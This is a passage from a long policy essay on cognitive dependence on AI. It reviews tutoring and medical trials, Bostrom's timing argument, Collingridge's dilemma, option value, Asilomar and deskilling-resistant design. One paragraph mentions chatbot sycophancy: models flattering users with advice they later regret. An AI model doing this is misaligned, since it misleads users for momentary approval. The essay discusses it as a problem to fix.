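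*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025), a World Bank study, tested a cheaper arrangement. First-year senior secondary students at nine public schools in Benin City, Nigeria, could attend twelve 90-minute sessions after school. They worked in pairs with Microsoft's Copilot, a free chatbot, while teachers supplied the opening prompts and kept them on task. On a paper test six weeks later, they scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than students the researchers had randomly left out, and 0.24 higher on the English questions alone. A standard deviation measures how spread out scores are, and a gain of 0.25 moves a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. They also scored 0.21 standard deviations higher on the ordinary school exam, which covered the whole year.

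But the comparison group had no extra lessons, so some of the gain probably came from having up to 18 more hours of supervised English. Only 759 of the 1,328 students in the draw took the final test, and more of the comparison group dropped out. The effect stayed positive when the researchers allowed for this. They equate the gain with 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling, but that figure is large partly because students normally learn little in a year.

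A larger trial in Sierra Leone avoided the problem of extra hours. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by Google and its partner Fab AI, covers 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes. For eight weeks, half the classes used Google's Gemini in about half of their normal lessons, and they finished 0.26 standard deviations ahead of the other classes. The margin of error is wide, from 0.03 to 0.49. Google was testing its own product, but an outside organisation wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which students had used Gemini.

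The longest trial had the smallest effect. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) followed remedial mathematics students in 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years. Some grades practised on the Khan Academy website with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which coaches students without giving them the answers. Students in these grades gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year more than those in grades that had the usual remedial lessons, which is about what the website achieves without AI. Nearly all students tried Khanmigo, but the typical student wrote to it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were very short answers or clicks on a suggested prompt.

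### Why these students gained when others lost

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that an ordinary chatbot helped students learn, whereas in the Turkish trial guarded tutors helped and ordinary chatbots harmed. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Half could use ordinary ChatGPT. On tests without AI, that half scored 0.28 standard deviations higher straight away and 0.21 higher a week later.

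| Trial | Students | Setting | Gain on tests (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Simone and colleagues | 759 | Extra sessions led by teachers, six weeks | 0.31 |
| *Teaching with Gemini* | 1,763 | Half of normal lessons, eight weeks | 0.26 |
| Oreopoulos and Low | About 2,500 | Remedial sessions, two years | 0.06–0.08 a year |
| Contractor and Reyes | 211 | One study session with ordinary ChatGPT | 0.21 after a week |

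The studies that found harm also tested students without AI, so the kind of test can't explain the difference. Time probably explains some of it. The American students all had the same 35 minutes, and most used all of it, so those with ChatGPT wrote less and read more. The Chinese students in the study by Strömberg and colleagues could finish their homework early, and they did. The Americans could also win more for correct answers on the test, which gave them a reason to learn the material as well as produce an essay.

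What students asked ChatGPT to do also mattered. Most users asked it to explain things, but about 9%, probably seven or so people, had it do the writing. Graders rated their essays far above the comparison group's, but a week later, writing alone, they had lost the whole advantage. This group is too small to prove much, and its members chose how to use ChatGPT. Better evidence comes from six experiments that Contractor and Reyes collected, in which researchers randomly assigned some learners to be steered away from ready answers. In four of the six, those learners did better on later tests.

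Teachers were present in the two African trials, and in Sierra Leone they wrote the lessons. Only 5% of the conversations there were mainly attempts to get direct answers. But stronger students gained more in both countries, so a good average may hide a widening gap between them and weaker students.

AI tutors may also do about as well as human ones. In *StudentBench* (2026), students preparing for the GRE, an American graduate admission test, learned about as much from AI as from human tutors. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a British trial with 165 pupils, had a similar result, though human tutors checked each of the AI's messages. They sent 76% of them almost unchanged. Most families who could use an AI tutor would never have hired a human one. Intensive human tutoring often costs several thousand dollars per student a year, while the Tennessee programme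 cost about $15.

### Medicine, science and access

The most convincing medical evidence comes from cancer screening. MASAI, a Swedish trial, randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening in which an AI system sorted scans by risk and sent most to a single radiologist. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the other, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group. Finding more cancers isn't always good, because some would never have harmed anyone. But slightly fewer women in the AI group developed cancer between screenings (1.55 per 1,000 against 1.76), though the difference could be chance. The trial has not shown whether fewer women die.

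Other results are less direct evidence that patients benefit. A Microsoft system correctly diagnosed at least 80% of 304 difficult published cases, while 21 doctors averaged 20%, but Margondai and colleagues point out that the doctors were generalists who could not search the internet or ask a colleague. They also cite a randomised trial in which AI assistance did not help doctors find more growths in the bowel, though other trials have found that it does. If a hospital gets no benefit from such a system, even a small loss of skill is not worth accepting.

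In science, AI's clearest success may be AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. It has made predictions for more than 200 million of them, and its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Biologists use these shapes to study diseases and design drugs. This year's AI proofs in mathematics are also finished results, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it. Medical benefits take longer to reach patients. Rentosertib, a drug AI helped discover, improved breathing in a trial of 71 patients with a deadly lung disease. That is promising, but a trial of this size can't establish that a drug saves lives. AI has not yet produced the cures for cancer and Alzheimer's that top the public's list of hopes.

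For some disabled people, AI restores autonomy. In 2024, researchers at the University of California, Davis, reported on a man who could no longer speak intelligibly because of motor neurone disease. Electrodes in his brain recorded his attempts to speak, and AI turned them into words with about 97% accuracy, so he could talk to his family and colleagues. He depends completely on the machine, but he can carry out his own choices better with it. Although this is only one patient, his case suggests that not all dependence is a loss.

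AI can also help where experts are scarce. In 2025, OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, compared nearly 40,000 patient visits. Clinicians whose AI software warned them of possible mistakes made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than clinicians without it, although patients did not report significantly better recoveries. AI may also help to train experts. *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction* pools four studies of surgical training, with 268 participants, and finds slightly better technique among those taught by AI. The certainty of this evidence is low, and better technique on a simulator does not show that more patients would survive.

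### Why the gains and losses are hard to add up

Suppose AI helps doctors find adenomas in 6 percentage points more of their patients. Suppose also that the contested Polish finding is right, and the same doctors, when working without AI, find them in 6 points fewer than they did before it was introduced. A hospital then breaks even if it uses AI in half of its examinations. Each further examination with AI improves the total, so by this calculation the hospital should always use it. But always using AI is also the policy under which a system failure would do the most harm, and nobody would notice the doctors' loss of skill until the system failed.

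The gains from AI are usually quick and easy to see, while the losses can be slow and hard to trace. A radiologist knows by the end of the day that she has read fewer scans, but a decline in her trainees' judgement might take ten years to appear and have several possible causes. Even an honest account written today would therefore probably understate the losses. It could also understate the gains, since a student who learns physics well at 18 may benefit for the rest of her life.

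AI often benefits some people and harms others. A patient gets a faster diagnosis while a junior doctor gets less practice, and the junior doctor's future patients may get worse care as a result. A single total of benefits and harms doesn't show who gains and who loses.

Finally, there is no common unit for comparing a cured disease with weakened judgement. Economists sometimes get round this problem by asking people how much they would pay to avoid each loss. People can estimate how much a bad back harms them, but someone whose judgement has weakened is poorly placed to say what good judgement was worth.

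### Three ways of weighing them

The most familiar method is to multiply each outcome's value by its probability and add up the results. Suppose a restriction delays treatments that would have saved 10,000 lives, but lowers the chance of a permanent loss of human control by one in a thousand. The restriction is worthwhile only if losing control would be at least as bad as 10 million deaths. This method at least makes people state their assumptions, and it includes patients who will never know that a treatment came too late. But nobody has a sound estimate of how much the restriction would reduce the risk. If the true reduction is one in a million, losing control would have to be at least as bad as 10 billion deaths, which is more than the number of people alive.

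A precautionary approach puts less weight on exact probabilities and more on whether a mistake could be corrected. People can relax rules that prove too strict, but if they lose the ability to run their institutions, they may not get it back. Giving up some benefit can therefore make sense if it keeps options open while evidence comes in. But restriction can also cause permanent losses, because people who die for want of a delayed drug gain nothing when the rules are relaxed. So precaution favours whichever policy avoids the larger permanent loss, and people disagree about whether that is restriction.

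Others treat autonomy as a right that no benefit can override. A hospital may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, even to save her life, and on this view an AI system may not manipulate her into agreeing, however good the result. This explains why manipulation seems wrong even when it gets someone to stop smoking. But the same right protects a person who wants to rely on AI. If an adult would rather have AI write her letters than learn to write them herself, a government that forbids this to protect her autonomy is overriding her own judgement.

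That reply has a limit. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person may not sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to give up all his later freedom. A society that handed its government to AI with no way to take it back would be much closer to that case than a person who asks a chatbot to write letters. So a rights-based view supports strong limits on manipulation and on irreversible collective choices, and much weaker ones on what adults do with a chatbot at home.

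### What delay costs

About 60 million people die each year, most of them from diseases or old age. If advanced AI could prevent many of these deaths, each year of delay would let more people die than any war has killed in a year. Bostrom develops this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, in which the player would have been safe had he not played.

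Suppose people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence, if it goes well, would keep their risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which works out at a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. Launching it then raises average life expectancy as long as

(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40,

where *p* is the probability of catastrophe. That holds for any *p* below about 97%.

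Even so, launching immediately may not be best, because *p* may fall if people wait. About 0.75% of people die each year. If *p* is 20%, a year's delay means those people lose an 80% chance of a far longer life, so in this simplified version the delay is worthwhile if it lowers *p* by more than about 0.6 percentage points. Safety researchers might well achieve that every year for a year or two, but probably not for fifty. In Bostrom's fuller models, the best choice is often to move fast until the system is nearly ready, then pause briefly before full use. He also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

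The calculation counts only people alive now. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom counted everyone who might ever live and reached almost the opposite conclusion. He argued that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. The two papers don't contradict each other, because they start from different moral views, but a reader who gives even modest weight to future generations should accept a much longer delay than the 2026 paper suggests.

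The comparison with surgery also leaves out consent. A patient can accept a 20% risk of death for herself, but whoever launches a superintelligence accepts it for everyone, including young people, who have the most to lose, and people who think AI is already moving too fast. The 1,400 years are also an assumption. If the gain were 20 years instead, the highest acceptable risk under the same formula would be a third.

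Bostrom's analysis also does not fully address the fear of being overtaken mentally. His bad outcome is that everyone dies, whereas the fifth premise describes people who live on without control, perhaps very comfortably. Someone who cares only about length of life would hardly count that loss of control as a harm, while someone who would refuse Nozick's experience machine might count it as a large one, and comparing life expectancies cannot settle their disagreement.

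The argument that early control would delay AI's benefits is strongest against a halt to all AI research. It has little force against a rule on using AI for homework, because such a rule would not delay cancer treatments.

### Which benefits need the harmful kind of reliance

Many of the largest benefits don't require people to stop thinking. Biologists can test AlphaFold's predictions in the laboratory, and mathematicians can check many proofs by computer. The patients who eventually benefit never need to talk to a chatbot. In the tutoring trials, the benefit depends on students doing the thinking, because students who leave it to the AI lose most of the learning.

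Breast screening is in between. Radiologists can keep reading scans, but they read fewer, and the time they save is part of the benefit. A hospital could have them read some scans without AI to stay in practice, but that would use up some of the time saved.

A person who can't afford a lawyer may have to rely on advice from an AI system that she can't check. This is risky, but she isn't losing a legal skill she had, and her alternative may be no advice at all. Limits on AI use that make sense for law students could therefore harm her.

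Saving time is the benefit that does require people to stop doing the work. A student who wants to finish homework sooner, or an agency that wants to manage with fewer caseworkers, saves time by leaving out the thinking. This also seems to be the benefit people want most. Students in Tennessee had a free tutor one click away that would help them think but wouldn't give them the answer, and most of the time they didn't use it.

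## Whether control has to come early

People who want AI mainly to save time may get used to taking quick answers from it long before anyone has measured the harm to their thinking. Part of the sixth premise is that waiting for that measurement would be a mistake, because by then the harm would be hard to reverse. This claim needs its own defence, because AI could do real harm to people's thinking and still leave them plenty of time to do something about it.

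### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow".

Even with more research, people can't fully know a new technology's effects early on. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that a young technology is still changing, and that its effects become clear only as people use it widely and build their work around it. In 2022, nobody could have measured how pupils learn in a school where everyone has a chatbot, because no such school existed.

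In 2014, John Frank Weaver argued that governments should regulate technologies such as AI "early and often", and the bioethicist Wendell Wallach called for control "upstream", before a technology is entrenched. Thierer (2018), in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism*, objects that Wallach is basically restating the dilemma. Thierer has a point, because a government that acts early still doesn't know what to prevent.

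Collingridge's own answer was to keep technology correctable. Genus and Stirling complain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that people often cite his dilemma without engaging with this part of his work. He wanted people to keep several options open so that they never relied on a single technology. He also wanted them to prefer systems in which they could find mistakes quickly and fix them cheaply, and to avoid decisions that they couldn't take in small steps. This flexibility costs money, because many small systems lose the savings that come with a few large ones.

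His warning signs were long lead times, large units, heavy investment and specialised infrastructure, all of which he found in nuclear power, high-rise housing and the American space shuttle. AI data centres have all four, but a school's chatbot subscription has none, and the school can cancel it at the end of the year. If mental dependence is hard to reverse, it must be mostly because of what happens to people and institutions while they use AI.

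Collingridge also described a trap he called the hedging circle. Energy planners expected demand to grow, so they built more power stations. Consumers then used more energy because it was available, which made the forecast seem correct. Something similar could happen if an education ministry expected every future job to require AI and put it into every lesson. Pupils would leave school able to work only with AI, and employers would have to provide it.

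### What could make dependence hard to reverse

People often relearn lost skills. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars when satellites seemed to make it unnecessary, then brought it back in 2015, partly because an enemy might jam or hack the satellites. It could do so because the textbooks and people who knew the method were still around.

Schools might not recover as easily if they waited a generation. Suppose they stopped asking 12-year-olds to write without AI in 2027. The first of those pupils would become teachers around 2037, and the last teachers who had learned to write without AI would retire in the 2070s. Bringing back unaided writing would be easy in 2030 and very hard in 2080. The change would be seriously hard to reverse, but only after decades, so it is more a reason to keep some teachers in practice than to act within months.

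Institutions can become dependent sooner. To stop relying on AI, a benefits office that has let its caseworkers go would have to pay to hire and train new ones while the AI still seemed to be working well. Collingridge named two further obstacles: competitors work on improving the same technology instead of exploring alternatives, and experts whose work depends on a technology tend to defend it.

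People may also fail to notice what they have lost, as the Turkish students did. Jolakoski and colleagues cite experiments in which ChatGPT raised participants' scores on logical reasoning, but the participants overestimated how well they had done. If everyone feels more capable, nobody will campaign for a return to the old ways.

This last obstacle is probably the easiest to remove, because a country can test a sample of people without AI every few years and publish the results, rather than rely on everyone to notice a decline. The testing has to start early, since a test that begins in 2035 can't show how people performed in 2026.

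### What the mathematical models assume

Nobody has followed AI users for decades, so several researchers have used equations to explore what might happen. Jolakoski's model follows two human abilities on a scale like that of an IQ test. *X* is fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, and *Y* is crystallised intelligence, which consists of accumulated knowledge and skills. Without AI, they change each year at roughly these rates:

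d*X*/d*t* = 8.37 − 0.244*X* + 0.125*Y*

d*Y*/d*t* = 2.13 − 0.155*Y* + 0.161*X*

The negative terms pull each ability back down as it grows. The last term in each equation represents how one ability supports the other, since reasoning helps people acquire knowledge and knowledge helps them reason. The two abilities settle at about *X* = 88 and *Y* = 105, close to the values the researchers assume for a person of 60.

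A third variable, *Z*, is the capability of machines. AI can strengthen or weaken any of the four coefficients attached to *X* and *Y*. Each change has a maximum size, and the share of it that takes effect is

*H* = *R*⁴/(*R*⁴ + 1), where *R* = *Z*/*C*

and *C* combines the two human abilities. *H* is close to 0 when machines are far weaker than people, one half when they are equal, and close to 1 when machines are far ahead. The researchers put *R* at 0.54 and *H* at 0.08, but they used a 2025 benchmark, and AI has improved a great deal since.

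The model allows for improvement as well as decline. Suppose AI makes reasoning fade faster but also helps people turn reasoning into knowledge, with each effect measured as a proportion of the coefficient it changes. If the helpful effect is smaller than the harmful one, knowledge and reasoning both fall. If it is between 1 and 1.89 times as large, people know more but reason worse. If it is more than 1.89 times as large, both knowledge and reasoning rise.

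The model can also produce a tipping point if AI weakens the contribution of reasoning to knowledge, which is 0.161 in the second equation. People then know less, so they also reason less well. As they decline, machines gain on them, *H* rises, and the contribution weakens further. A tipping point exists if the maximum reduction in the contribution is at least 1.234 times its original value. If the maximum is 1.5 times, people's abilities no longer have a stable level once the part of machine capability that doesn't depend on humans passes 11.98 points. I calculate from the paper's figures that AI has removed about 64% of the contribution by then.

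This describes how decline could become irreversible, but it is not evidence that it will. The researchers chose a range of possible AI effects instead of measuring them, and they call irreversible decline a hypothesis. The threshold of 1.234 also depends on how much of their knowledge people would keep without any help from reasoning. It falls to 0.89 if they would keep none and rises to 1.87 if they would keep 30%, and the data on ageing are not enough to tell which assumption is right.

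A bigger problem is that *Y* has fallen to about 33 at the tipping point, on a scale where the average is 100 and the standard deviation is 15. That is below 40, the lowest score the researchers treat as interpretable when they search for other kinds of behaviour in the model. If machines improved slowly, people would therefore suffer an enormous and obvious decline before reaching the point of no return. If machines improved quickly, there would be less warning. The model also represents humanity as one average person, so it can't show what happens if some people keep their skills.

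*Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) describes a more believable trap, because in its model anyone can recover a skill by practising. Each person chooses between working alone and working with AI. Working alone brings a benefit proportional to skill, which grows with practice and fades with AI use. Working with AI brings a fixed benefit, minus a penalty that grows with the number of users because their work becomes too similar. People tend to copy whoever is doing better.

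In the simplest version of the model, working alone at full skill is worth 1. Most people keep working alone until the benefit of AI reaches about 0.93, when nearly everyone switches to using it. If the benefit then falls, they don't switch back until it drops to about 0.33, because their skills have faded and working alone is worth less to them. A few years of heavily subsidised AI could therefore change how people work long after the subsidy ended.

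The trap mostly disappears in a version that tracks each person's skill separately, where people switch to AI at about 0.96 and back at about 0.79. People who keep working alone stay skilled, so others can see that working alone is still worthwhile and copy them. A minority who keep practising could make it much easier for everyone else to reverse their dependence. But the population can also split into highly skilled people and people who can do little without AI.

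In these models, the assumptions about relearning determine whether dependence is permanent. In *The enrichment paradox*, people learn in proportion to the skill they still have, so someone with none can never relearn, even after all AI is gone. This is hard to accept for individuals, since every skilled adult began with no skill, but it makes more sense for a society that has lost its last teachers. In *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026), as AI becomes more capable, more people end up with low skill, but AI's help looks beneficial for longer.

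### The value of waiting

Economists have a way to calculate when an uncertain and irreversible harm justifies delay. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) introduced it for decisions such as whether to develop a natural area. A developer who builds on a wilderness can't restore it, while leaving it alone keeps both choices open. The value of this flexibility is called option value. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, uses the term quasi-option value for the value of the information that people gain by delaying an irreversible commitment.

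Suppose, purely for illustration, that free use of AI brings benefits worth 10 in each of two periods, but with probability *p* also causes a permanent loss of 100. Restricting AI in the first period gives up the first 10, but people find out in time whether AI is harmful, and they keep the limits only if it is.

| Policy | Value if AI is harmless | Value if AI is harmful | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
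| Free use | 20 | −80 | 20 − 100*p* |
| Restriction in the first period | 10 | 0 | 10 − 10*p* |

Restriction is better when 10 − 10*p* is greater than 20 − 100*p*, which is true when *p* is greater than 10/90, or about 11%. A government that thought AI was 85% likely to be harmless would still be right to restrict it for the time being.

Now suppose the harm is only 20 and people can stop it after the first period by giving up AI. Free use is then worth 20 if AI is harmless and −10 if it is harmful, or 20 − 30*p* on average. Restriction is better only when *p* exceeds 50%. The same government should now allow free use and watch what happens.

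All of this assumes that people learn something during the restriction. If they don't, a government that lifts the limits has lost 10 and faces the same risk as before. Keeping the limits permanently is worth 0, which is better than free use only when *p* exceeds 20%. Waiting therefore makes sense only if people might learn something in the meantime. At a *p* of 15%, for example, restriction is worth 8.5 with learning and at most 0 without it, while free use is worth 5.

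Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, show that anyone who ignores the chance to learn will undervalue waiting. They add that going ahead with something irreversible can still be right, but the benefits have to be larger to justify it.

### What people could learn during a restriction

Fisher and Hanemann also distinguish information that people can get through separate research from information they can get only by going ahead. Biologists can study the medicinal value of a forest's plants without clearing the forest, but an oil company has to drill to find out whether there is oil off the California coast. The case for some drilling is stronger when only drilling can answer the question.

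*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) applies this to AI. If only real use reveals harm, and people can stop using AI, the need to learn is a reason to adopt it faster. In the reversible version of the example, unrestricted use is better than never using AI as long as *p* is below 67%, even though the first period alone has an expected loss once *p* is above 50%. If adoption is irreversible, a regulator who is optimistic about AI should slow adoption down, while a pessimistic one may have reason to allow a little use to learn whether AI is harmful.

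Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, reach the more cautious conclusion that society should adopt a transformative technology slowly at first and faster later. They also find that if harms grow in proportion to benefits, society should adopt a more powerful technology more slowly. But Gans points out that in their model people learn about the risks as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology.

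Research on AI and thinking falls between these assumptions. The Turkish school trial found harm within four sessions, without requiring every school to adopt a chatbot. A small trial can be worthwhile even when the harm is permanent. Suppose a tenth of people use AI freely in the first period of the example, everyone else waits, and the trial shows whether AI use is harmful. The expected value is one-tenth of the value of free use plus nine-tenths of the value of restriction, or 11 − 19*p*. This beats free use for everyone when *p* exceeds 11%, and a permanent ban when *p* is below about 58%. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* also recommends small experiments over a pause.

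But a trial can miss effects that appear only when almost everyone uses AI. Gans gives the example of a new social media algorithm that looks harmless at first but changes behaviour more broadly once a company deploys it. A trial in ten schools couldn't show what happens to education when employers stop believing that any applicant wrote his own essays, and a one-year restriction couldn't reveal harm that takes ten years to develop. Use may be the only way to learn about slow effects on whole societies, and the 11% threshold doesn't apply to them.

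### Asilomar, where scientists paused first

The best-known case of early restraint comes from genetics. In 1972, Paul Berg and his colleagues at Stanford University made recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, using a virus that can cause cancer in animals. Some scientists feared that bacteria carrying such DNA might escape from a laboratory and make people ill.

In July 1974, Berg and others published a letter in the journal *Science* asking researchers everywhere to stop two types of experiment until they had met to discuss the dangers. *Trust in Science* describes one type as putting genes for antibiotic resistance or toxins into DNA able to copy itself, and the other as doing the same with DNA from animal viruses. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities,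 1973-1980*, they all observed the moratorium.

Seven months later, about 150 scientists, along with lawyers and others, met at Asilomar in California. They lifted part of the ban and agreed on rules for the rest. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* sums up these rules in two principles: researchers should plan containment as part of each experiment, and the strength of the containment should match the estimated risk.

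At an earlier Asilomar meeting in 1973, Francis Black of Yale warned that safety precautions would slow research and said that scientists who hoped to control cancer should accept some risk. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* quotes his speech, an early version of the argument that people die when research is delayed.

The feared epidemics never came, and within a few years American authorities relaxed the rules as evidence grew that the danger was smaller than it had seemed. In *The recombinant DNA controversy*, Berg and Singer (1995) described the conference as the start of an exceptional era for science. They had helped organise it, so they were hardly neutral, but the field clearly survived the pause. The pause fits the option-value example well, because scientists gave up a little, learned something, and then went ahead.

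In October 2026, a reader's letter in Newsday's *Musings* (2026) urged AI companies and scientists to hold a meeting like Asilomar. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, had already examined the conference for lessons about AI, asking how easily the scientists could delay their work and how concrete the problem was. The answers make Asilomar a weak guide to mental dependence. The moratorium covered two types of experiment. Laboratories could test the danger without exposing the public, and no one outside relied on the work. AI developers could agree on safety tests for new models at a meeting, but they would have much less control over what happens afterwards in classrooms and offices, where people would lose their skills.

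### Social media, where limits came late

Facebook opened to the general public in 2006. The first national ban on social media accounts for children under 16 took effect 19 years later, in Australia in December 2025. By then social media had billions of users, and a teenager who gave it up alone risked losing touch with friends.

Collingridge expected the effects of a technology to be clear by the time it became hard to control, but social media is already hard to control and researchers still disagree about how much it harms teenagers. They disagree partly because so many teenagers use it that few comparable non-users are left. This supports early measurement more than an early ban. If governments had introduced social media to some schools or regions before others, they would know much more about its effects today.

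On the other hand, Australia did act after 19 years, so late control is possible. It may be less effective than early control would have been, but nobody can yet say by how much.

AI is spreading faster. Gans notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. Chatbots at home are past the early stage, and any new limit on them would take away something people already have. It is therefore too late for early control of AI as a whole, but uses that are still rare, such as an AI system that decides court cases without a judge, could still be controlled early.

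### Objections to acting early

Early rules can be wrong and still last a long time. In 1954, after a psychiatrist blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency and the US Senate held hearings, American publishers adopted a code that restricted depictions of crime, horror and disrespect for authority. Scholars later found that the psychiatrist had distorted his evidence, but the last major publishers didn't abandon the code until 2011. Even the prospect of a rule can discourage patenting. Gans cites research in which patenting of implants fell by 35% after it became possible that product liability would be extended.

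The OECD notes that a policy's own costs can be irreversible. A company that closes a research programme because of a ban may not reopen it when the ban ends. Asilomar shows that early rules can be loosened, but the scientists bound by them also had the standing to argue for changing them. A rule with an expiry date would be safer, since its supporters would have to make the case for it again with better evidence.

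Early rules may also protect the largest companies, which can spread the cost of complying over millions of customers. If only two or three chatbots survived, each one's mistakes would affect more people, and the rules would have removed options that Collingridge advised keeping open. This is a good objection to expensive licences for AI developers, but a much weaker one to limits on use, because a rule that pupils sit exams without AI costs a new AI company nothing. Gans suggests that governments could also fund alternative designs for AI, since by the time a harm appears the dominant design may be too far ahead for anyone to switch.

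Restraint is harder to secure between rivals. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) compares Asilomar with the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect a month after the conference. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and secretly built a vast biological weapons programme. Restraint in genetics fared better. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) describes how a European scientific organisation helped produce guidelines on both sides of the Atlantic, though the countries involved were mostly friendly and their scientists knew one another.

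The comparison suggests that restraint fails when a rival has a lot to gain from cheating. This problem applies to limits on developing the most advanced AI models, but not to most limits that would protect people's ability to think. If one country makes its students do their own homework and another lets AI do it, the second country gains no advantage and may end up with worse engineers.

The most common objection is that critics have blamed writing, novels, radio, comics, television and video games for ruining minds, and civilisation has survived them all. This record is a good reason to doubt fears that rest only on intuition. But survival doesn't show that nothing was lost, and the list leaves out technologies that did turn out to be harmful. Genus and Stirling mention Kehoe, the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure.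 Cars burned leaded petrol for decades, and lead damages children's intelligence. The people who warned about it early were right, but controls came too late for children who had already breathed it in.

The false alarms do affect *p*. If nine in ten such fears about new technologies have been mistaken, and nothing else is known about AI, *p* would be 10%. That is just short of the 11% at which restriction becomes worthwhile in the irreversible example, and far below the 50% needed in the reversible one. A little evidence specific to AI, such as the school trials, would raise *p* above the lower threshold but leave it far below the higher one. The record of false alarms is therefore a strong argument against early limits on habits that people can still break, but a weak one if the habits would be irreversible.

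## What early control could consist of

People can still break most of their habits of using AI, which is a reason to prefer inexpensive measures that a later government could undo. Companies could change how their AI products behave, and schools and employers could restrict where people use them. Governments could outlaw some of what the companies do, or stop developers from building more powerful AI. Each measure addresses a different fear, so a treaty on superintelligence may not help someone who worries about deskilling.

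### Changing how the product behaves

The guarded tutor in the Turkish trial protected learning by withholding answers. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) tested whether people would ask for fewer answers when answers were still available. In August 2026, 704 adults in Britain practised on 10 fraction problems and then solved 6 alone. One group practised without AI. The others had an assistant that explained the method and gave the full answer only if they asked for it.

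After each problem, some people read a short message about how they had used the assistant and what that meant for their practice, but the message did not tell them to ask for less. Others earned points for effort, with a correct answer worth 10 points if they had asked for guidance or no help, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the full answer.

| Group in the experiment by Maier and colleagues | Practice problems on which people asked for the full answer | Test problems solved alone |
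|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback messages | 13% | 67% |
| AI with points for effort | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 10% | 64% |

Across both feedback groups, the messages cut requests for full answers by about 5 percentage points and raised test scores by about the same amount, or a third of a problem out of six. Maier and colleagues count both effects as significant, but they used one-sided tests, which can detect a change only in the predicted direction. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on test scores includes zero.

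The messages seem to have worked by breaking up runs of requests. After asking for one full answer, people asked for the next one 56% of the time if they got messages and 70% of the time if they didn't.

The points did not significantly change either outcome. People with points and no messages used the assistant less, but when they used it, they still asked for the full answer 63% of the time. They may have given up helpful explanations along with the answers. The points had no cash value, so a stronger reward might work better.

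Even with the messages, people did only about as well as those who had practised without AI. The test also came straight after the practice, so nobody knows whether the benefit lasts.

Having the assistant explain first may have mattered more than either addition. Fewer than 40% of the people with AI alone ever asked for a full answer, whereas 61% of the AI group in Liu's second experiment used their chatbot mainly for answers. Maier and colleagues also found no significant harm from AI alone. The two experiments differed in other ways, but having to ask explicitly could discourage people from taking answers they don't need. This would add little inconvenience, since someone in a hurry only has to ask.

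Refusing to give answers at all has more drawbacks. Maier and colleagues cite research in which refusals discouraged weaker learners and made them more dependent on the system, and other research in which students found ways around the restriction. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude already offer learning modes that guide students towards an answer, but the students who most want a quick answer are the least likely to turn these modes on.

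These measures address deskilling in people who are trying to learn. An accountant who wants a finished report has no use for hints. Her main risk is cognitive surrender, so the interface could prompt her to enter her own estimate before showing the AI's. Maier and colleagues cite experiments in which such prompts helped people judge AI advice more critically. The prompts take time on every question, though, so they make most sense where a mistake would be serious.

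To reduce sycophancy, developers could train models on what serves users in the long run rather than what pleases them immediately. A company could ask users a month later whether they still stood by a decision and give those answers more weight than an immediate thumbs-up. Claude users' ratings suggest that this would catch advice people regret but could miss false beliefs, so developers would also need to check the advice for accuracy. They would have to store personal conversations for longer and would gain more say over what counts as a user's interest.

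A company that makes its chatbot less flattering or slower to give answers may lose customers to one that doesn't. If these changes work, that is a reason to require them of every company. But the evidence so far supports larger trials more than a legal requirement.

### Rules for schools and skilled work

Schools could hold exams without AI. This costs little and shows teachers what pupils can do, but it doesn't ensure that pupils practise. The Chinese students knew that closed-book entrance exams would decide which school or university they attended, and many still let AI do their homework.

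Schools could move some practice into lessons, where a teacher can see who is doing the work. The Turkish and Chinese studies support this, at least for mathematics and other subjects in which pupils learn by solving problems. Practising in class would leave less time to teach new material. Schools could recover some of that time by having pupils read or watch explanations at home, where a chatbot that answers questions might even help.

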